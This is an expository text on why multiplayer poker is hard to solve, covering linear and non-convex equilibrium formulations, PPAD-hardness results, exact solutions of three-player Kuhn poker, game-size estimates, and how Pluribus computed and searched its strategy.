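In the river example used earlier to explain CFR, the pot holds 16 chips, the bettor may bet 8, and the bettor has the winning hand half the time. Write b for the bettor's bluffing rate with a losing hand. If the caller always calls, the bettor earns 24 with a winning hand and loses 8 with each bluff, which averages 12 − 4b over all deals. If the caller always folds, every bet earns 16, and the average is 8 + 8b. The bettor wants the highest payoff v that is safe against both replies:

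maximise v, subject to v ≤ 12 − 4b, v ≤ 8 + 8b and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.

The two limits meet at b = 1/3, where v is 10⅔ chips. This value of b is the equilibrium bluffing rate that CFR was slowly approaching. The caller's matching problem is to hold the bettor to as little as possible. The solution is to call two thirds of the time, which gives the same v.

A problem with a linear goal and linear constraints is a linear program, and computers routinely solve very large ones. Two-player poker fits this form because one player's gain is the other's loss. The bettor can plan for the worst reply without knowing how often the caller will call, so the only probabilities in the constraints are the bettor's own.

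In a longer hand, a player's own probabilities also multiply, so the chance of bluffing three rounds in a row is the product of three bluffing rates. Game theorists avoid these products with the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, such as "bet, then bet again". Linear constraints make the probabilities of all the ways to continue after "bet" add up to the probability of "bet". The number of variables grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, while the number of complete strategies grows exponentially.

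### Three players: products of probabilities

With a second opponent at the table, a bettor with nothing wins the 16 chips only if both opponents fold. If the first folds with probability f and the second then folds with probability g, a bluff earns 16fg − 8(1 − fg) on average. The bettor is willing to bluff sometimes and give up otherwise only if that average is zero, which requires fg = 1/3.

With one opponent, the same condition fixes the folding rate at a third. With two, many pairs of folding rates satisfy it. For example, the first opponent can always fold while the second folds a third of the time, or the other way round. Halfway between these two solutions, both fold two thirds of the time, so the product of their folding rates is 4/9 and bluffing earns 2⅔ chips. This midpoint is not a solution, which makes the problem non-convex. In a linear program, a solver can always reach the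 best answer by improving a poor one in small steps. In a non-convex problem, it can get stuck and may have to search many separate regions to find a solution.

Planning for the worst case no longer helps either, because what the bettor loses can go to either opponent. Each player needs a separate set of conditions. In a game where players act once and simultaneously, write x, y and z for the three players' probabilities and u₁(i, j, k) for player 1's payoff when the three choose actions i, j and k. Player 1's conditions are, for every action i,

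r(i) = v₁ − Σ y(j) z(k) u₁(i, j, k), with r(i) ≥ 0 and x(i) r(i) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs j, k. Here v₁ is the most player 1 can earn against the other two, and r(i) is how far action i falls short of it. The last condition means that player 1 either never uses an action or loses nothing by using it. Ganzfried's formulation has the same structure, with sequences in place of actions.

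In a two-player game that is not constant-sum, the only probabilities in the sum are the y(j), and the only product left is x(i) r(i). Older algorithms can solve that problem exactly, though sometimes slowly. At a nine-handed table, the sum would contain products of eight probabilities.

### Nash's three-player poker

John Nash solved a three-player poker game by hand in his 1951 paper *Non-Cooperative Games*. The deck is large, with equal numbers of high and low cards. Each player antes two chips and gets one card. The players take turns passing or opening with a two-chip bet, and once someone opens, the others may call or fold. If everyone passes, they take back their antes. Otherwise, the players with the best hands among those who bet share the pot.

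The game has a single equilibrium, in which everyone calls with a high card and folds a low one. The table gives the opening rates and the average results.

| | Opens with a high card | Opens with a low card | Average result in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 30.8% | never | −0.147 |
| Player 2 | 82.6% | 4.4% | −0.096 |
| Player 3 | always | 63.5% | +0.243 |

Player 1's opening rate is (21 − √321)/10, an irrational number. The square root comes from multiplying probabilities. If player 3 bluffs after two passes, the bluff wins four chips if both opponents have low cards and loses four otherwise. Player 3 will mix bluffs and passes only if the chance that both opponents have low cards is exactly one half, and that chance is the product of one term for player 1 and one for player 2.

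Two-player games with whole-number payoffs always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. Three-player games may have no such equilibrium, as here, so a program that works in fractions can only approximate the answer. This hardly matters at the table, since a player could round 30.8% to 31% and lose almost nothing. But it is why theorists who study how much computation it takes to find equilibria usually ask for an approximate one, in which no player can gain more than a stated limit by deviating.

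### PPAD: a solution that exists but is hard to find

Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm noted that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and that discovering one would have surprising consequences for the theory of computation.

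Theorists place the problem of finding an equilibrium in a class called PPAD, whose problems all have a guaranteed solution. They don't argue that it is hard in the usual way, by proving it NP-complete, because that method suits questions about whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists. Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan (2015) explain in *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* that no problem in PPAD can be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect.

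A PPAD problem resembles following a very long line to its end. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, describe a restricted version. Every point on the line has a name made of m binary digits. One small circuit computes the next point from any given point, and another computes the previous one. The starting point is known, and the task is to find the end. There must be one, because the line never branches or rejoins itself and the number of names is finite. But if m is 100, the line could have about 10^30 points, and a computer taking a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to walk it. (In PPAD's own defining problem there may be many lines, and any end other than the known start will do.)

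Some algorithms for games follow such a line. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for two players, changes the set of actions in use one at a time until it reaches an equilibrium, and in some games this takes exponentially many steps. That does not rule out a faster method, but Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in three-player games would make it possible to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Problems in PPAD with this property are called PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players.

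With Shang-Hua Teng, they also showed that computing an equilibrium to even modest accuracy is hard. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) restates their theorem that if two players have r actions each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/r by deviating is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. The paper also cites a theorem by Kousha Etessami for games played over several moves, such as poker. If players never forget what they have seen or done, finding an approximate equilibrium stays within PPAD for any number of players. By this measure, games with nine players are no harder than games with two players whose interests are not directly opposed.

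Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack a fast algorithm. The main evidence that none exists comes from cryptography, where researchers have shown that such an algorithm would break certain assumptions behind secure systems. Batziou and colleagues list more than a dozen of these results, including one from 2026 based on a lattice problem called Short Integer Solution.

### The dummy player

Poker is a constant-sum game, which helps in computing an equilibrium with two players but, in general, not with three. Brown and Sandholm give a short argument for this. Take any two-player game and add a dummy player who makes no decisions, pays the other two their combined winnings, and collects their combined losses. The three payoffs add up to zero, and the new game has the same equilibria as the original because the dummy has no choices to make. A fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games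 would therefore solve every two-player game, and with it every problem in PPAD. Adding more dummies extends the argument to nine players.

The argument also applies to heads-up poker in a card room that takes a fee from each pot. The card room is then the dummy player, and strictly speaking the linear program no longer applies. The theorem doesn't establish whether a small fee makes the game much harder in practice.

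### How much accuracy theory can promise

Even a rough approximation of an equilibrium, which might be enough for a poker player, can take a long time to compute. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed error, two-player games in which each player has n actions require time of about n^(log n). The proof assumes that the line-following problem takes roughly exponential time, which is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. An older algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta runs in about this time, so the result is close to the best possible. The growth is slower than exponential, but with a thousand actions and a base-2 logarithm, n^(log n) is already around 10^30.

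Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced the guaranteed error for two players to about 0.3095 of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a guarantee of one half for three players, and a rule that an error of α becomes 1/(2 − α) when one player is added. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the last two rows of this table.

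| Players | Guaranteed error, as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.875 |

An error of 1 would guarantee nothing, because no player can gain more than the whole range. Deng and colleagues prove, under the same hypothesis that Rubinstein used, that for every error below 1 there is some fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. The rise towards 1 is therefore probably unavoidable, and in this respect the number of players does make the problem harder.

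All these guarantees are far too weak for poker. In the standard heads-up research format, a player can win or lose 200 big blinds in a hand, so the payoff range is 400. An error of 0.31 of that range would let a player gain about 124 big blinds a hand by changing strategy, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand. The threshold that Bowling and colleagues used for limit hold'em, 1 mbb/game, is 1/400,000 of this range. Poker therefore requires the kind of accuracy that Chen, Deng and Teng proved hard to compute.

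### What changed in 2026

In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes these algorithms and shows that many results based on the hypothesis still hold with slightly weaker bounds. Rubinstein's theorem assumes a separate version of the hypothesis, for PPAD. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only small factors in the exponent, and the original PPAD version already allows for savings of that size. His theorem therefore still rests on the same assumption.

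That year, OpenAI also strengthened the case that equilibria are hard to find by proving the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Earlier work had shown that, if the conjecture held, finding an approximate equilibrium would be PPAD-hard in some many-player games, even if a fixed share of the players could be left dissatisfied.

Efficient algorithms can find correlated equilibria in games written out as payoff tables. However, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2026) proves that approximating one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a region bounded by linear constraints. A player's strategies in sequence form make up such a region, but hardness for polytope games as a class does not show whether the problem is hard for poker.

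Hardness also limits what learning can achieve. If players could always reach equilibrium by repeating some easily computed adjustment, the adjustment rule would be a fast algorithm. In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that no efficient rule of this kind exists unless every PPAD problem is easy, even if the rule only has to work in games without special coincidences in their payoffs. They support the conjecture for three families of learning rules.

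### What hardness does not show about poker

None of these theorems is about poker. PPAD-hardness proofs construct artificial games whose payoffs encode the circuits that define an End-of-the-Line problem. Poker's payoffs follow from a ranking of hands and a few betting rules, and a game with that much structure may be much easier to solve than the worst case. Two-player zero-sum games, for example, are an easy special case of the generally hard problem of computing an equilibrium.

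The theorems also describe how running time grows across an infinite family of games, whereas nine-handed hold'em with given stacks is one game of fixed size. Even a proof that poker becomes hard as the deck grows wouldn't establish how long the 52-card game takes to solve. Nor does a polynomial-time algorithm guarantee that a particular game can be solved in practice. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has a linear program that a computer could solve in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree is so large that nobody could write the program down.

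Self-play has already come closer to equilibrium than the theorems guarantee. Ganzfried recalls a 2010 experiment in which CFR produced a strategy profile for three-player Kuhn poker where no player could gain more than 0.0045 by deviating. That is small but not negligible, since player 2 loses about 0.021 chips a hand in equilibrium. Checking such a result is much easier than finding it, because once the other players' strategies are fixed, one player's best reply can be found by solving a linear program.

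### Exact solutions of three-player Kuhn poker

The three-player version of Kuhn poker, with four cards, has 48 information sets and 601 nodes in its game tree. In a 2025 paper, Ganzfried wrote the game's equilibrium conditions as a non-convex program and ran Gurobi, a commercial solver, on it for 24 hours without finding an equilibrium.

It succeeded in 2.47 seconds after Ganzfried removed the dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative, whatever the opponents do. These are calling with the lowest card, folding the ace (the highest card), calling with the queen (the second-lowest) after a bet and a call, and checking the ace after two checks. Removing them cuts the tree to 415 nodes and roughly halves the number of product constraints. An equilibrium of the smaller game is still an equilibrium of the full one, because no player would gain by bringing back a dominated action.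 But Ganzfried warns that many games may have few dominated actions to remove. In hold'em, some folds are plainly wrong, but most decisions with middling hands have no action that is always worse.

Only one of the methods in Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, solved the smaller game. It assumes that players make random errors and follows the equilibrium as the errors shrink. It took 43 seconds on the smaller game and 2 minutes 34 seconds on the full game, where its answer is presumably a close approximation. Gurobi and Gambit reached different equilibria in the smaller game, with player 1 losing 0.0208 chips a hand in Gurobi's and 0.0276 in Gambit's.

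In 2026 Ganzfried solved the full game by adding limits on the size of the variables. The solver uses these limits in a method called spatial branch-and-bound, which solves many small linear programs that approximate the real problem more and more closely. It replaces each product y × z with a new variable, constrained only by linear inequalities that depend on the ranges of y and z. If both range from 0 to 1, then at y = z = ½ the inequalities allow the new variable any value from 0 to ½, although the true product is ¼. When an answer violates the true products, the solver splits the range of one variable and tries each part separately. If it splits y's range at ½, the inequalities for either half force the new variable to be exactly ¼ at that point.

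The inequalities depend on the ends of each variable's range. For the condition x(i) r(i) = 0, where r(i) is the shortfall of an action, an upper limit R on the shortfall gives

x(i) + r(i)/R ≤ 1.

If a player uses an action half the time, the linear program then limits that action's shortfall to R/2. Without a limit, the linear program allows a shortfall of any size. Payoffs in three-player Kuhn poker run from −2 to +4 chips, so no action can fall short by more than 6. Ganzfried also derived limits for a second set of variables, which serve the same purpose as v₁ at each information set. For each set of variables, he tried no limits, one uniform limit, and finer limits for individual variables. The table gives the solving times in seconds.

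| Limits on shortfalls | No limits on values | Uniform limit on values | Finer limits on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none found in 300 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| Uniform | 1.85 | 16.27 | 2.62 |
| Finer | 13.47 | 3.32 | 10.70 |

Any limit was better than none, but tighter limits did not reliably reduce the running time. Using both uniform limits took 25 times as long as using only the one on values. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences among the eight successful versions may mean little. The gap between them and the version without limits is much clearer. It came from better algebra on an ordinary laptop processor, which supports the idea that some of the computing time is avoidable.

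According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, an implementation of an exact algorithm solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but failed to solve the five-card game in 8 hours, and no other exact algorithm is known to have solved it. The extra card raises the number of information sets only from 48 to 60, and approximate methods can handle both five and six cards. Exact methods also scale poorly in simultaneous games with random payoffs. In Ganzfried's 2025 tests with three players, increasing the number of actions per player from five to six raised the average solving time from half a second to seven seconds.

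Bowling and colleagues essentially solved a vastly larger two-player game, but they accepted a small error and used far more computing power, so it isn't fair to compare their result with a laptop's search for an exact answer.

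## The view that the obstacle is the size of the game

Heads-up limit hold'em looked too big to solve until 2015. People who see multiplayer poker as a problem of scale expect better hardware and engineering to overcome it in the same way. *SpinGPT* (2025), which describes a program for three-player poker tournaments, puts heads-up limit hold'em at 10^13 nodes and heads-up no-limit at over 10^160. It says that each additional player increases the number further, which makes exhaustive search infeasible.

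The history of the limit game gives this view some support. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, calculated that plain CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve it, which was out of reach for ordinary hardware, though Johanson thought it "at least conceivable" that hardware would catch up. Two years later Bowling and colleagues published a solution that used compression and a faster version of the algorithm to get around the memory limit. Fu and colleagues still describe a direct implementation at this size as physically impossible, which suggests that the solution owed more to engineering than to better hardware.

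### Betting sequences multiply

Suppose n players play one betting round in which anyone may make a single bet of fixed size and nobody may raise, as in Kuhn poker. If everyone checks, the round ends in just one way. Otherwise one of the n players bets after everyone in front has checked, and each of the other n − 1 players then calls or folds. The number of ways the round can end is therefore

1 + n × 2^(n−1).

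With three players this is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. There are 24 ways to deal three cards from a four-card deck, so three-player Kuhn poker should have 24 × 13 = 312 end points, which is the number Ganzfried gives.

Raises make the count grow faster. In limit hold'em, players can make up to four bets in each round after the flop. Following every possible check, bet, raise, call and fold gives this many decision points in one round:

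n × (1 + 24 × 5^(n−1) − 54 × 4^(n−1) + 40 × 3^(n−1) − 10 × 2^(n−1)).

Adding a ninth player multiplies this number by more than six, compared with 2.25 for the one-bet round. The table lists both counts alongside the number of ways to deal the private cards.

| Players | Endings of a one-bet round | Decision points in one limit round after the flop | Ways to deal everyone's private cards | Starting hands for one player |
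|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 1.6 million | 1,326 |
| 3 | 13 | 171 | 1.8 billion | 1,326 |
| 6 | 193 | 174,630 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1,326 |
| 9 | 2,305 | 55 million | 5 × 10^26 | 1,326 |

Hold'em has four betting rounds, and the number of possible betting sequences multiplies from one round to the next. In the heads-up game, the betting can lead to the flop in 7 ways, from the flop to the turn in 9 and from the turn to the river in 9. Each river round has 10 decision points, so the river has 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 in all. For *Abstraktionsansätze in Multiplayer Poker*, a German thesis on simplifying multiplayer limit hold'em, Bunten (2017) wrote a program to make the same count for three and four players. The last column below applies Johanson's allowance of 16 bytes per available action to these counts.

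| Players | Decision points in the betting | Information sets | Information sets with equivalent suits merged | Memory for plain CFR, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,378 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 523 |
| 3 | 9.7 million | 5.3 × 10^17 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 4.8 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 390 million |

If affordable memory doubled every two years, it would take about 22 years to go from having enough for heads-up poker to having enough for three players, and another 17 to have enough for four. Nine players would take far longer. Even if we count only the nine-player hands in which nobody folds before the river, there are 658 ways through the pre-flop betting and 5,266 through each of the next two rounds, followed by 55 million decision points on the river. Multiplying these by the 56 billion combinations of private and shared cards a player can see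 by then gives more than 5 × 10^28 information sets.

Early folds reduce the problem less than one might hope. Situations with only two players left make up 54% of the decision points in the three-player game and 37% in the four-player game, although Bunten had expected them to be a small part of the tree. A program that solved only these situations and left the rest to another method would still have to solve an enormous game.

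### Joint deals matter less than their number suggests

The number of ways to deal two private cards to each of n players is 52!/(2^n × (52 − 2n)!), which rises even faster than the betting counts. This number overstates the difficulty of a full table, because a strategy needs entries only for what its own player can see, not for the whole deal. A player has one of 1,326 starting hands at a table of any size, or one of 169 if equivalent suits count as the same. The number of card combinations a player can see on the river is also the same, 56 billion, with one opponent or eight.

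A game can have far more end points than information sets. Nine-player Kuhn poker with a ten-card deck has 3.6 million deals and 2,305 ways for the betting to end, which makes 8.4 billion end points. But when players act, they know only their own card, which is one of ten, and the betting so far, which is one of 2,304 situations. The game therefore has only 23,040 information sets, and the regrets and average strategies for all nine players would fit in less than a megabyte.

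CFR doesn't need to go through every joint deal either. Brown and Sandholm computed the blueprint for Pluribus, their six-handed program, with Monte Carlo CFR. Each iteration deals one random hand, plays it out with the current strategies, and works out how much better one chosen player would have done with other actions. The estimates from single hands are noisy, but the luck of the deal averages out over many iterations. The program learns slowly about rare situations, such as a pot in which five players reach the river.

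The input a program needs at each decision doesn't have to grow much as players are added. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of simulators for training programs to play games with hidden information, describes a limit hold'em situation with 72 + n numbers, where n is the number of players. Of these, 52 represent the cards the player can see, 20 represent how many raises each round has had, and n represent the player's position. The total is 74 numbers with two players and 81 with nine. The input is this small partly because it includes the number of raises but not who made them.

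### How large the no-limit games are

Bet sizes can affect the size of a game far more than the number of players does. In 2009 the no-limit game in the annual computer poker competition had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400. In 2010 the competitors changed the blinds to $50 and $100 and the stacks to $20,000. Stacks were still 200 big blinds, but players could choose their bets in much finer steps. According to Johanson's exact counts, the change raised the number of information sets from 1.4 × 10^48 to 6.4 × 10^161.

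Hardly any of that increase makes poker harder to play well, so the number of decisions in a game is a poor guide to its difficulty. Johanson sees little benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000. Nine-handed limit hold'em is smaller than either of these heads-up games. A betting round with 55 million decision points and at most three actions at each can end in at most about 110 million ways, so the whole game has fewer than 10^43 information sets.

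Better hardware alone can't solve the larger heads-up game, because plain CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). To deal with the size of no-limit poker, a solver has to leave out most of the game.

Estimates for more than two players are scarce. Poker Skill's *Why Poker AI Is Hard (Especially 6-Player No-Limit)*, an article on a poker-training site, gives a "conservative floor" of 10^172 decision points for six-handed no-limit hold'em. It multiplies the heads-up game's 10^161 decision points by about a trillion, because six players have that many times more private deals. But a decision point depends only on what one player can see, so the extra private deals don't add decision points. The multiplication would make more sense for complete game states, which include everyone's cards. The heads-up game has 6 × 10^164 of these, which would give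 around 10^176 for six players.

Neither calculation includes the extra betting at a six-handed table. The true number of decision points may well exceed 10^172, but the article doesn't show that it does. There seems to be no published count for nine-handed no-limit hold'em.

### Comparing hands when several ranges share one deck

When a hand reaches a showdown, CFR has to work out how well each private hand does against the opponents' ranges. With five shared cards on the table, a player can have any of 1,081 private hands, and a single opponent can have any of the 990 that use none of the same cards. That makes about 1.07 million pairs, but a program can avoid comparing them one at a time by sorting the hands by strength and going through the list once, keeping a running total of the probability that the opponent has something weaker. For each hand, it subtracts the share of that total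 from hands that contain either of the player's cards, which it tracks with a separate running total for each card. After sorting, the work grows with the number of hands rather than the number of pairs.

A second opponent complicates this shortcut because the opponents can't both hold the same card. If two aces are among the shared cards, either opponent might have the other two, but they can't both have them. A program that multiplied the probabilities from their separate ranges would include this impossible case. There are 966 million valid combinations of three private hands with two opponents, and about 6 × 10^25 combinations of nine hands with eight opponents.

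A program can keep more running totals to correct for cards shared by one pair of opponents. But eight opponents form 28 pairs, and the corrections affect one another. The program can instead ignore the overlaps, which introduces a small error in most situations, or pick the opponents' hands at random, which introduces noise.

Brown and Sandholm report that during play Pluribus uses Monte Carlo CFR early in the hand or when the subgame is large. Otherwise it uses a version of CFR that samples only chance events, such as the shared cards, and handles whole ranges together. The worst case is rare because most players at a full table fold long before the showdown.

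### Coarser strategies for the same memory

A program can fit a larger game into the same memory by treating more hands as identical. Bunten estimates that a three-player limit strategy has to use about a thousandth as many groups of hands as a heads-up strategy of the same size. One of the first three-player programs from the University of Alberta distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands in each round. Its designers also cut the maximum number of bets on the river from four to three so that the game would fit in memory.

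Grouping hands throws away differences that can affect the right play. Fu and colleagues describe a player holding the ace and nine of spades when the flop is the nine of hearts and the jack and queen of spades. The player has a pair of nines and needs one more spade for a flush. If both nines were tens, the hand would look much the same, but the king of spades would complete a straight flush. A program that groups the two hands plays them identically, while one that separates them has to learn two very similar strategies from scratch.

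Commercial developers face the same trade-off. Poker Skill reports that its six-player engine sorts hands into 200 groups in each round after the flop, whereas the heads-up program Libratus used 1.25 million on the river. The company says it can't use finer groups because the six-player tree is so much wider. The engine's finished strategy has 2.8 billion entries, and without any grouping of hands after the flop it would have about 9 × 10^15.

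Researchers have found ways to get more out of limited memory:

- Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, describes a three-player program that used finer groups in situations that seemed more important. It won the three-player limit events of the 2012 computer competition and took less memory to build than the 2011 winner. Gibson then found that CFR could produce a strategy of equal quality in a quarter of the time and half the memory by keeping only the current strategy and dropping the average.
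- Bunten proposes forgetting the order of the raises after each betting round and keeping only who is still in, how much each player has paid and who raised last. This shrinks the betting tree about 13-fold with three players and 109-fold with four, so the saving grows with the number of players. These are counts of situations, and it remains to be seen how well a program would play after forgetting so much.
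- Fu and colleagues let each hand draw on a weighted mixture of shared strategies, so that similar hands can play similarly without playing identically. In their two-player tests, exploitability fell faster than with ordinary grouping for the same amount of memory.

This supports the idea that engineering can make up for some of the growth in the game's size. But a more detailed model of the game helps only if the algorithm finds a good strategy in it.

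### Searching only part of the way

Programs can also save memory by storing a coarse strategy and working out the details during play. A search that stops before the end of the hand must estimate the value of each position where it stops, which in poker depends on the players' ranges. DeepStack gets its estimates from a neural network that takes both players' ranges as input.

The network's input grows slowly as players are added. A range consists of 1,326 probabilities, so two players need 2,652 numbers and nine need 11,934. Most of the computation goes into training the network, which learns from solved examples. The designers produce each example by choosing a range for every player and solving the rest of the hand. With more players, each example takes longer to solve, and there are many more combinations of ranges to cover. Brown and Sandholm describe this approach as extremely demanding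 computationally, even without the extra players.

Libratus avoided these estimates by searching only when it could solve to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm think this would also take too much computation with many players, because the remaining betting tree is much bigger.

For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm adapted a method that needs less computation, which they had developed with Brandon Amos for two players. Where the search stops, each player still in the hand chooses one of four ways to play the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. If the searching player's strategy is unbalanced, such as betting only with strong hands, the opponents can switch to a way of playing that exploits it. The program therefore doesn't need a separate estimate for every combination of ranges. Brown and Sandholm had already used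 the two-player version to beat two leading heads-up programs on a computer with only four cores.

The amount of computation still rises with the number of players. If each player has four possible continuations, two players have 16 combinations, six have 4,096 and nine have 262,144. The program uses sampling, so it doesn't have to evaluate every combination, and several players have usually folded by the time the search stops. The computation was manageable with six players, since Pluribus played on two ordinary server processors.

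### What a faster computer would not fix

Nine-handed no-limit hold'em is too large for any known method to solve exactly. Heads-up no-limit hold'em also remains unsolved because of its size, but it has a clear mathematical target and an algorithm that provably approaches it. Since a game that large still has both, something other than size must explain why they are lost when a third player joins.

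Three-player Kuhn poker with five cards has only 60 information sets, so memory is no obstacle. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried ran CFR on this game for 20,000 iterations. The deviation gain fell quickly over the first several hundred iterations and later rose significantly. A faster computer would only have reached the worse strategies sooner in this experiment, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it gives a better guarantee in the same time, because more iterations reduce the guaranteed error.

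The nine-player Kuhn game described above would be a harder test, though the game is still small. An ordinary computer could go through all 8.4 billion end points and measure exactly how much any player could gain by changing strategy. But no known algorithm is guaranteed to bring that gain close to zero in a reasonable time. Even if one did, a player using the resulting strategy would have no guarantee of how well they would do against eight opponents who had chosen different strategies.

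## The view that strong play is enough without a solution

The six-handed program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019. Its algorithm has not been proven to reach an equilibrium with six players, and even an equilibrium strategy would not have guaranteed a profit. Brown and Sandholm argued that a program for six-player poker should aim to beat people consistently, including elite professionals, whether or not its strategy satisfies any solution concept.

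Libratus beat four leading specialists at heads-up no-limit hold'em, even though nobody has solved that game. If a program can also beat top specialists when it faces five opponents, the missing theory matters less to anyone who just wants to play well. But this argument depends on how good the matches are as evidence.

According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the result surprised even Sandholm, who had not believed after Libratus's win that a program could do as well against more players. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, told the magazine that two-player techniques already worked fairly well with three players, but it had been unclear whether they would reach the highest professional level. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit*, the games researcher Julian Togelius calls the step from two players to six "actually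 a big deal".

### How Pluribus computed its blueprint

Pluribus learned its blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, by playing against itself, with no records of human games. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 to rent. Libratus used around 15 million core hours for a two-player game, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

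The supplement to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes how they made the game smaller. They limited the blueprint strategy to between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, with the most options before the flop. On the turn and river, the first raise could only be half the pot, the whole pot or all-in. These limits left 665 million betting sequences, of which self-play reached 414 million.

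The blueprint treats all 169 types of starting hand separately before the flop. In each later round, it sorts hands into 200 groups and plays every hand in a group the same way. There are 1,286,792 different combinations of private and shared cards on the flop, so an average group contains about 6,434 of them. On the river, an average group contains about 12 million.

Brown and Sandholm also changed the sampled form of CFR in two ways:

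- **Early results count for less.** The first iterations come from nearly random play, which makes their regrets misleading. Every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes, the program shrank its running totals, first to 1/2 of their size, then to 2/3, then to 3/4 and so on. By the end, regrets from the first ten minutes counted for 1/41 of their original size and those from the last ten for 40/41.
- **Bad actions get less attention.** After 200 minutes, the program skipped actions with very negative totals in 95% of iterations, except on the river or where the action ended the hand. This saved time and made the coarse groups less of a problem. If good players would have folded most of the 6,434 combinations in a group before the flop, the group's strategy can concentrate on the rest.

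Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that averaging CFR's strategies has no theoretical benefit with six players, but they still averaged them. For the rounds after the flop was dealt, they averaged snapshots saved every 200 minutes, which nearly halved the memory they needed.

### How Pluribus searches during a hand

Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint before the flop. It searches for a better strategy in that round only if at most four players remain and an opponent's raise differs by more than $100 (one big blind) from every raise size in the blueprint. From the flop onwards, it always searches.

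Pluribus begins its search with a range for every player, which assigns a probability to each of the 1,326 possible hands. These probabilities start out equal, and Pluribus updates them after each betting round as if opponents had followed its own strategy. If that strategy would always raise with one hand and raise a quarter of the time with another, a raise quadruples the probability of the first hand relative to the second. Searching from ranges computed this way is the naive kind of subgame solving, which can leave a strategy exploitable even with two players. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round, so its model allows opponents to have played differently at any point in that round.

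Pluribus then builds a small game that starts from these ranges. It keeps every hand distinct in the current round, sorts hands into 500 groups in later rounds and usually considers at most five raise sizes. If an opponent bets some other amount, Pluribus adds that bet to the small game and searches again.

If three or more players see the flop, the search on the flop stops at the start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. The search continues to the end of the hand on the turn and river, and on the flop with two players. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early cut the computing resources needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

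At each stopping point, every remaining player, including Pluribus itself, chooses between the blueprint and its three variations. The earlier two-player method from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* gave this choice only to the opponent, which made the searching player too defensive. To make the variation that folds more, Pluribus multiplies each folding probability by five and then scales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, this variation folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%.

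Finally, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the hand it has, which keeps its bluffs and strong bets in balance. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds. Pluribus does not adjust to particular opponents, so it plays the same way against someone who bluffs constantly as someone who never does.

### The matches against professionals

In one of Brown and Sandholm's two test formats, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Players kept fixed aliases so that the others could learn their habits, and everyone knew which player was Pluribus. The program won 48 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per hand).

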